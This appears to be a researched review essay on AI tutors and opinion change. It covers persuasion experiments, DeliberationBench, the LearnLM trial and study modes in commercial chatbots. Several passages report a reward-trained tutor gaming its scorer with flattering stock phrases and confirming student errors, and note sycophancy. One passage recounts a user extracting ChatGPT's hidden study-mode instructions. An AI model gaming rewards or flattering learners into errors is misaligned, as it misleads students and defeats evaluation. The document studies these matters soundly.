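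*Beyond argumentation*, a working paper from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, describes a closer test of questioning. In two experiments with a total of 5,000 people, an AI asked participants to give arguments for their own views on contentious US policies. In the experiment on gun regulation related to mental health, participants with extreme positions moderated them more after this Socratic dialogue than after writing down their reflections or having an AI correct their grammar. In the other experiment, on abortion, handguns and voter identification, participants with extreme positions again became more moderate than those who received only grammar correction, and donations across party lines increased. The results after a month were mixed.

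People who give an extreme answer tend to give a less extreme one when asked again. That should happen in every group, including those that did other activities, so it can't explain the difference between the groups. The working paper attributes the moderation to people considering more alternative perspectives, since the quality of their arguments did not improve.

But if the model's default position was moderate, people drifting toward it would have produced the same result as people reflecting with an open mind. Testing an issue on which the model's default position is extreme would help to separate these explanations. If people at both extremes still moved toward the middle, the model's default position could not be the reason.

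### The size and duration of the changes

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, instructed a chatbot to move people's moral judgements in a chosen direction. They recruited 53 people at the University of Hong Kong, who rated the immorality of various acts on a scale from 1 to 9, such as a manager promoting a relative who does her job badly. Each participant then discussed four of the acts with the chatbot for five minutes each. The chatbot was instructed to lower ratings above 5 and raise ratings below 5. For four other acts, participants instead chatted about neutral subjects, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs.

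Among the 47 people who answered again after two weeks, high ratings fell from an average of 7.48 before the conversation to 6.98 right after it and 6.81 at the follow-up. Among the 26 who also had low ratings, these rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and then to 4.67. The immediate changes were about 6% and 16% of the scale. Ratings of acts participants had not discussed stayed about the same on average. The differences between the immediate and later ratings were not statistically significant, although Teng and colleagues describe the effects as growing stronger over the two weeks.

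So a chatbot using much the same method made people's judgements stricter in some cases and more lenient in others, which suggests that it was steering them and not merely reminding them of what they already believed. However, it always pushed toward the middle of the scale, and unusually high or low ratings tend to move that way on their own. The stable average for the other acts doesn't rule this out, because their high ratings could have fallen while their low ones rose. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses excluded this explanation. Choosing the direction at random for each act would have avoided the problem.

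The chatbot ended every reply with an open-ended question, which Teng and colleagues included to keep the conversation going. Judged only by their form, these questions might seem to leave people to reason for themselves. Participants rated the chatbot no less likeable or convincing than the one that discussed cats and dogs. Teng and colleagues infer that people were unaware of its influence, but people can like a chatbot and still notice that it is influencing them.

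A chatbot that openly disagrees with people can also change their opinions. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026), 83 students and chatbots using GPT-3.5, now long obsolete, discussed whether economic growth helps environmental protection. The researchers told one chatbot always to oppose the student, another always to agree, and a third to give one argument for each side.

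After five to ten exchanges, 16 of the 27 students with the opposing chatbot (59%) had changed their answer or were no longer sure of it, compared with 9 of the 27 with the agreeing chatbot (33%) and 9 of the 29 with the balanced one (31%). The difference between the opposing and balanced chatbots was significant. Song and colleagues call the difference between the opposing and agreeing chatbots significant in their summary of findings but not in their main analysis. The counts give a p-value of about 0.06, which supports the main analysis.

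A third of the students changed their answer even after talking to a chatbot that only agreed with them. There was no group without a conversation, so it is unclear how much of this change came from the chatbot and how much from thinking about the question again. The opposing chatbot influenced students even though they trusted it less than the other groups trusted theirs. But it argued instead of asking guiding questions, and its position depended on what the student had said, not on GPT-3.5's prior.

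The best evidence on how long such changes last comes from Hackenburg and colleagues' much larger sample. They contacted people again a month after a conversation with GPT-4o and found that 36 to 42% of the immediate effect remained. At that rate, a 10-point shift would shrink to about 4 points. A student might talk to a tutor several times in that month, but no participant in these experiments had repeated conversations about the same question over weeks.

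### What people conclude after talking to a model left to its defaults

Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) did not tell the models in *DeliberationBench* to persuade anyone, so their experiment bears more directly on the claim about priors. They wanted to know whether models influence people's political opinions in a desirable way. This is hard to measure because people disagree about which changes are desirable, so the study used deliberative polls as a standard.

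In a deliberative poll, organizers first ask a random sample of citizens for their opinions on a set of proposals. The citizens then read balanced briefing materials, discuss the proposals in small groups and question experts who disagree with one another. At the end, the organizers ask for their opinions again. The difference between the two sets of answers is an estimate of how public opinion would change if people had the time and information to think the subject through.

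Hewitt and colleagues took 65 proposals from four US polls between 2019 and 2023. Some were about taxes, benefits, voting rules or energy, such as whether the government should give every adult $1,000 a month. More than half were about how chatbots should behave, such as whether they should be as human-like as possible.

The researchers then recruited 4,088 people in the US and asked each of them for their opinions on the proposals under one of 12 topics. About three quarters of them discussed the topic with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. The model's only instruction was not to reveal its name or the company behind it. The rest, the control group, talked to one of the models about travel. Afterwards, everyone gave their opinions again.

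The participants were supposed to question the model, rather than the other way around. The opening message, which participants could edit, included "Can I ask you a few questions to explore my own views on this?" The experiment therefore measures how a model's default answers influence people more than how its default questions do. A tutor that withheld its answers would probably influence people less, or at least differently.

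Discussions of the assigned topic lasted ten minutes on average. About 44% of the people who had one said it changed their views. On a scale from 0 to 10, answers changed by an average of 0.94 points in either direction on the political proposals and 1.30 points on the proposals about chatbots. Some of that change is ordinary variation, since people rarely give exactly the same answer twice.

For each proposal, Hewitt and colleagues compared the average change in support after talking to a model with the average change in the deliberative poll. Proposals that had gained support in the polls also tended to gain it after conversations with the models. The association was significant for both the political proposals (p = 0.02) and those about chatbots (p = 0.01). The control group showed no such association, so neither using a chatbot nor answering the questions a second time explains it.

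The six models did not differ significantly in how they changed people's opinions, even though participants found some much more enjoyable and convincing than others. This would make sense if the models have similar defaults, as comparisons of their survey answers and invented facts suggest. But only about 43 people discussed each topic with each model, so the experiment could have missed moderate differences.

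### Whether opinions converged

If a model draws everyone toward the same default answer, people's opinions should become more alike. For example, if Democrats and Republicans are 2 points apart on a proposal and everyone moves a tenth of the way toward the model's position, the gap shrinks by 0.2 points, wherever that position lies.

Hewitt and colleagues found no such convergence. The average gap between the parties shrank by 0.31 points in the deliberative polls but grew by 0.03 points after conversations with the models. The reported p-value of 0.71 suggests a margin of error of roughly 0.16 points for the latter change. The overall spread of opinion grew slightly, though not significantly more than in the control group.

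This is evidence against a strong pull toward one shared answer, at least in a single ten-minute conversation. A weaker pull could have gone unnoticed, particularly on proposals about chatbots if the parties barely disagreed about them to begin with. Sycophancy could also have hidden a pull toward the model's own view by offsetting some of it, since a model that agrees with both Democrats and Republicans pushes the parties apart. Hewitt and colleagues suggest sycophancy as a possible reason the parties did not converge, but did not test for it.

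The experiment would need only a few changes to test guiding questions. The researchers would measure each model's prior on all 65 proposals beforehand and instruct the models to ask one question at a time without giving an opinion. Proposals on which a model's prior and the deliberative poll point in opposite directions would be the most informative, because people's opinions could then follow only one of them.

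### Whether deliberative polls track the truth

A match with deliberative polls doesn't show that a model leads people toward the truth. Hewitt and colleagues chose the polls because the procedure is fair, and they don't claim that its results are correct. They acknowledge that experts have to select the briefing materials and that no selection is entirely neutral. They also accept that a model might sometimes do better than a poll, for example by giving people a relevant fact that the poll's participants lacked, in which case it would be wrong to penalize the model for the difference.

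It is also hard to use the benchmark to rule out drift toward the model's prior. Experts who write briefing materials draw on published research and commentary, and language models have learned from much of the same text. The polls are several years old, so reports of them may also be in the training data. A model could therefore move people in the same direction as a poll by drawing them toward its prior. If the experts and the training text shared a mistake, the model would still score well.

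The standard is still better than none. If the models had pushed opinions in arbitrary directions, or toward positions that people abandon once they are better informed, the association with the polls would probably have been absent or negative. The conversations seem to have moved people in roughly the same direction as balanced information and discussion would.

How close the conversation brings participants to the truth depends on the proposal. Whether to give every adult $1,000 a month depends partly on facts, such as whether people who receive the money work less. Researchers could measure whether participants' beliefs about those facts became more accurate after the conversation. The decision also depends on how much someone values equality, free choice or low taxes. For that part of the question, a deliberative poll can show only what people came to think.

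## Classroom trials and tutoring products in use

In experiments on opinion change, the conversations lasted minutes, and the chatbots mostly argued or answered questions. In schools, students use AI tutors week after week, usually to learn material for a test. Researchers running trials in schools want to know whether the tutors teach well, so they mostly measure whether students answer questions correctly.

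### The LearnLM trial

LearnLM is a version of Google's Gemini with extra training for teaching. Google's LearnLM team and Eedi, an online mathematics platform, tested the model for seven weeks with 165 students aged 13 to 15 in five UK secondary schools (*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, 2025).

The students worked through short units of multiple-choice questions. Each question has three wrong options, and Eedi links each one to a common misconception. A student who got the first question of a unit wrong received help and then tried the same question again.

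The researchers randomly assigned 91 students to receive a pre-written hint about their misconception, and 74 to chat with a tutor. Whenever one of the 74 needed help, the platform chose at random between a human tutor and LearnLM. A student could therefore get both at different times, and the screen didn't show which one she was chatting with.

LearnLM's instructions were to tutor in "a clipped, Socratic style", ask one question at a time, address the student's specific misconception and never give the answer. They also contained the question, the student's wrong answer, an explanation of the mistake and a worked solution. In one example, the student has to evaluate 2*r*² − 4*r* when *r* = −2, and the worked solution substitutes −2 into each term to get 16. Several of the sample replies in the instructions point to a particular step, such as "What happens if we multiply these two numbers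 first?" If LearnLM funnelled students, the instructions could be as much a cause as the training data.

Seventeen experienced teachers supervised LearnLM, approving, editing or replacing each message it drafted before the student saw it. They approved 74.4% of the 3,617 drafts unchanged. The most common reason for edits was pacing (44.3%). Typically, the draft would have prolonged discussion of the reasoning when the student already had the answer and wanted to move on.

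Some of the teachers' edits made the questioning narrower. In one session about a graph, LearnLM drafted a question about what subtracting 0 from 20 meant in this context, and the teacher replaced it with "So how many students are in the class?" Another teacher said in an interview that her main goal had been to identify the misconception herself. LearnLM's drafts prompted more questions like "Okay, what made you think that was the answer?" These are only two examples, but in both the model's questions were more open than the teacher's.

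The table shows the estimated share of students who answered correctly after each kind of help, adjusted for their earlier performance.

| Help received | Same question, second try | Any later question in the unit | First question of the next unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-written hint | 65.4% | 86.8% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor | 91.2% | 94.9% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM with a supervising teacher | 93.0% | 95.4% | 66.2% |
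| None needed | – | – | 69.0% |

Both kinds of tutoring were clearly better than hints at correcting the original mistake. LearnLM's lead over human tutors on the next unit is less certain. The difference is 5.5 percentage points, with a 95% credible interval from −1.4 to 12.4, and the researchers put the probability that LearnLM was better at 93.6%. The comparison uses 704 tutoring sessions with at most 74 students, so the sessions are not independent. The result is also for LearnLM working with a teacher rather than on its own.

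The researchers report five factual errors, or 0.1% of all drafts. Only one was mathematical, a message that gave the highest common factor of 6 and 9 as 2. In three others, LearnLM got details of the exercise or the student's answer wrong, and in the fifth it inserted Chinese characters. However, the teachers who looked for errors after the trial reviewed only the 926 drafts that they or their colleagues had changed, so they would have missed any mistake in a draft that a teacher had approved unchanged.

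### Why LearnLM's prior could do little harm

The trial's design made it harder, in several ways, for training data to lead to a wrong conclusion. LearnLM had the correct answer in its instructions, so its own answer didn't matter much. It also didn't have to guess what had gone wrong, as the tutor of the child who wrote 52 − 38 = 24 did, because it had a diagnosis that Eedi had guessed from the option the student chose. A teacher could stop a misleading question, and if one got through, the student's second try would probably expose it.

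Eedi's diagnosis could be wrong, since a student may guess or choose an option for a reason nobody thought of. LearnLM's questions would then address a mistake the student hadn't made. But this error would come from Eedi's question writers, not from LearnLM's training data.

The design protected students' methods less well than their answers. A student could also evaluate 2*r*² − 4*r* by rewriting it as 2*r*(*r* − 2), which gives −4 × −4 = 16. Suppose she tries this, makes a sign error, and LearnLM leads her back to substituting into each term. If she gets 16 on her second try, this counts as a success in the trial. Tutors in simulated programming sessions often led students away from sound methods like this, but the LearnLM trial didn't record students' methods, so nobody knows how often it happened there.

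The LearnLM team attributes part of the trial's success to its subject, mathematics, which has precise answers, distinct errors and tested explanations of those errors. The team thinks the trial offers little evidence about subjects such as history and literature, where students have to interpret and argue.

### A curriculum graph written by a language model

*Hey Chat, Can You Teach Me?* (Tio, Sinha and Varakantham, 2026) describes a tutor for people learning outside school, where nobody supplies a diagnosis or a syllabus. The learner types what she wants to learn about, such as tariffs and sanctions. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, first breaks the topic into at most 20 subtopics and records which ones a learner needs before others. The subtopics form a graph with basic concepts such as international relations at the bottom and the learner's question at the top.

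A small program then selects the next subtopic to teach. Tio and colleagues trained it by trial and error, with a reward for getting a learner through the whole graph quickly. A language model generates a Socratic question about the chosen subtopic and assesses whether the learner's reply shows understanding. Based on this assessment, the program stays on the subtopic or moves to another.

Tio and colleagues measured how often simulated learners mastered every subtopic within 100 turns, on ten topics that included atomic structure, democracy and human rights. Two small language models succeeded in 78% and 82% of sessions when the program chose the subtopics. Gemini 3 Flash succeeded in 23% and GPT-5 mini in 3% when they had to choose the subtopics themselves. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini both reached 100% when they could see how much practice the learner still needed, so their difficulty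 was in judging the learner's progress from the conversation.

These figures measure only the order and pace of teaching. Each subtopic has a hidden number *k*, on average about 3, and after *n* interactions the simulated learner gives a good reply with probability *n*/*k*, capped at 1. The probability is zero if the learner hasn't mastered the earlier subtopics. Another language model then puts the good or bad reply into words. The content of the tutor's questions doesn't affect the outcome, so a leading question, an open question and a pointless one would all teach this learner equally well.

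The model's prior mainly influences the tutoring before the first question, when the model writes the graph of subtopics. For the minimum wage, it might list supply and demand, then price controls, then unemployment. If it left out the case of one dominant employer, the tutor would have no subtopic for questions about it, because the graph stays fixed for the whole session. If a student brought up her town's only factory, the tutor would reply and then ask its next question about price controls.

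But a graph is much easier to check than a tutor's habits. A teacher can read 20 subtopics before the lesson and add any that are missing, whereas she would have to read many transcripts to notice that a tutor never asks about dominant employers.

### Training a tutor to be Socratic by reward alone

Tio and colleagues also tried to train a Socratic tutor without a graph. They used a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and had a larger model score each finished conversation, giving one point for each of five qualities: managing the learner's mental load, encouraging active learning, making learners reflect on their thinking, stimulating curiosity and adapting to the learner.

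The trained tutor learned to earn points by starting almost every turn with phrases such as "That's great to hear! You mentioned that you're…" and repeating the learner's words. In one conversation, the learner said that the Pythagorean theorem gives the perimeter of any triangle. The tutor told her she was right by calling this a great insight, but then hinted at the correction by asking whether the theorem could apply to right triangles specifically.

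Because none of the five points depended on accuracy, Tio and colleagues worried that tutors trained this way would confirm students' mistakes, and had GPT-4.1 count how often they did. It found 40 cases in about 148,000 words from their own tutor, or 0.27 per 1,000 words, and 0.62 per 1,000 in SocraticLM, an earlier tutoring model. It found one case in the original Qwen model's text, but that sample was only 679 words, too few to show whether the training made tutors more or less likely to confirm mistakes. Repeated phrases also make the trained tutor's rate look lower, because they add words without adding claims.

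The experiment points to another possible source of default questions. This tutor's habit came from what another model rewarded, and it would probably have been much the same whichever view of a subject the training text favoured. Anyone looking for signs of a tutor's prior in its questions has to separate those signs from habits like this one.

### Study modes in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini

OpenAI added a study mode to ChatGPT in July 2025. According to OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* (2025), the mode combines Socratic questions, hints and prompts for reflection, and at launch it used the ordinary model with written instructions. OpenAI acknowledged that this could make the mode behave inconsistently and said it planned to train the behaviour into its models later.

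The software developer Simon Willison got ChatGPT to print its study mode instructions on the day the feature launched. Several different requests produced the same text, so it is probably genuine. The extract in Willison (2025), *OpenAI: Introducing study mode*, tells ChatGPT to build on what the user already knows and to use small steps "so the user discovers the answer for themselves". It also tells ChatGPT to "always know the next step". Both phrases suit a homework problem with one solution. If a student asks about the minimum wage, a model that follows them has to pick an answer, or at least a direction for the conversation, and it would presumably use its prior to do so.

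OpenAI's current help page, *Using study mode in ChatGPT*, describes more open questions. ChatGPT may ask what the student already knows, where she got stuck or what step she would try next. It can work from her notes or textbook, which would give it a source other than its training. It can also draw on memories of earlier chats, a feature that made several models more sycophantic in tests of personal advice. OpenAI warns that study mode can make mistakes and sometimes gives a direct answer. Neither the launch announcement nor the help page mentions contested topics or how study mode responds when a student uses a valid but unexpected method. OpenAI's general rules for its models may still apply to contested topics.

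Anthropic's version is called Learning mode. *Introducing Claude for Education* gives two sample questions, "How would you approach this problem?" and "What evidence supports your conclusion?" The first is open, so a tutor that followed the student's reply could let the student keep their own method. The second would suit a debate about the minimum wage as well as a physics problem, provided that Claude asked it of students on both sides of the debate. Anthropic's *Navigating AI in education together* promises a focus on "principles instead of solutions". That focus isn't always neutral, since economists who disagree about the minimum wage often start from different principles. Anthropic first offered the mode to universities and then opened it to everyone, according to Engadget's *Anthropic brings Claude's learning mode to regular users and devs*.

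*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* notes that Google has built LearnLM's teaching abilities into its general Gemini models, and recommends Gemini 2.5 Pro to anyone who wants to repeat the trial. The trial's low error rate may not carry over to students who use Gemini at home, without the worked solution, diagnosis and supervising teacher that the trial provided. The trial's instructions also don't show how Google has told Gemini to question students in its own products.

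These all describe what the developers intend. A model instructed to ask open questions may still ask leading ones, and only transcripts can show how often.

### What test scores can't detect

OpenAI tested study mode in a randomized trial with more than 300 college students preparing for exams in neuroscience and microeconomics. One group studied with ordinary online resources such as Google Search and YouTube, and two had access to different versions of study mode. According to OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026), the students with study mode scored about 15% higher in microeconomics. In neuroscience the difference was too small to distinguish from chance, and technical problems had cut into some students' study time.

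The exam would have revealed whether a tutor taught false microeconomics. But suppose study mode taught every student the argument that a café hires fewer staff when wages rise, and never mentioned the case of a dominant employer. These students would do well on an exam question about a wage floor in a competitive market. Their scores could rise while they all came to hold the same view of the minimum wage for the same reason.

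OpenAI agrees that test scores are too narrow. It is developing measures with the University of Tartu and Stanford that also cover motivation, persistence, memory, creativity and students' reflection on their own learning. It is studying these measures with nearly 20,000 students in Estonia. One records how far students direct their own studies instead of following the model. This comes close to measuring who chooses the topics, but OpenAI lists no measure of whether students end up with more similar opinions or methods.

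Two trials of ordinary chatbots measured variety. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had 211 undergraduates learn about an unfamiliar technology and write an essay, with or without AI. Students with AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher on a test right afterwards, and their essays were no more alike than the other students'. The essay result is mild evidence against a narrowing of what students write, though about a third of the students allowed to use AI didn't use it.

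Similarity between texts is also an indirect measure of similarity between opinions. One of the essay tasks asked whether technology, cost or policy is the most important barrier to carbon capture. Two students can both choose cost and write quite different essays. Counting how many students chose each barrier would have measured their opinions directly.

In the other trial, more than 1,000 first-year students at Bocconi University in Milan wrote marketing advice for the university shop. OpenAI's *Better answers, broader thinking* (2026) reports that access to GPT-4o raised their marks by almost one point out of five and made their advice more like that of experts. A separate exercise in reasoning about cause and effect widened the range of students' ideas but didn't raise their marks. The researchers noticed the wider range only because they also analysed the texts by computer. Students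 who had both GPT-4o and the exercise produced as much variety as those who had only the exercise, so GPT-4o doesn't seem to have undone the benefit.

Students in both trials decided what to ask, whereas a Socratic tutor chooses the questions. A field study of such a tutor would first have to record the model's prior on each contested question and its preferred method for each problem. Without those records, researchers could not tell whether students had moved toward the model's views and methods or just toward one another's.

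It would then need each student's opinion before and after, because an average doesn't show whether opinions have converged. Suppose three students give probabilities of 30%, 50% and 90% that a higher minimum wage eliminates many jobs, and the tutor's prior is 70%. If each student moves halfway toward the tutor, they end at 50%, 60% and 80%. The average rises by about 7 points, while the gap between highest and lowest falls from 60 points to 30.

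To measure the variety of students' methods, the researchers would give students new problems to solve without help and record how they solved them. A simple measure is the chance that two randomly chosen students use the same method, which is higher when there is less variety. If 40% use one method and 30% use each of two others, that chance is 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.34. If tutoring changes the shares to 80%, 10% and 10%, it rises to 0.66. This could happen even if every student solved every problem correctly both before and after tutoring.

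The transcripts would show who first raised each consideration, the student or the tutor. Some weeks later, the researchers could ask students for the best arguments on both sides and check whether the tutor had raised all of them. They should also test what students believe about the underlying facts, since opinions may converge because everyone has learned something true.

Human teachers also narrow the methods their students use. If one teacher's students all factor an expression and another's all substitute, methods vary little within each class but still vary across the school. A single AI tutor could lead both classes to the same method. A trial would miss this loss of variety if it compared students only within a class, or if it switched students between human and AI tutors, as the LearnLM trial did. Researchers would have to assign whole schools to one kind of tutor for several months,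 then compare the variety of methods across all the schools in each group.
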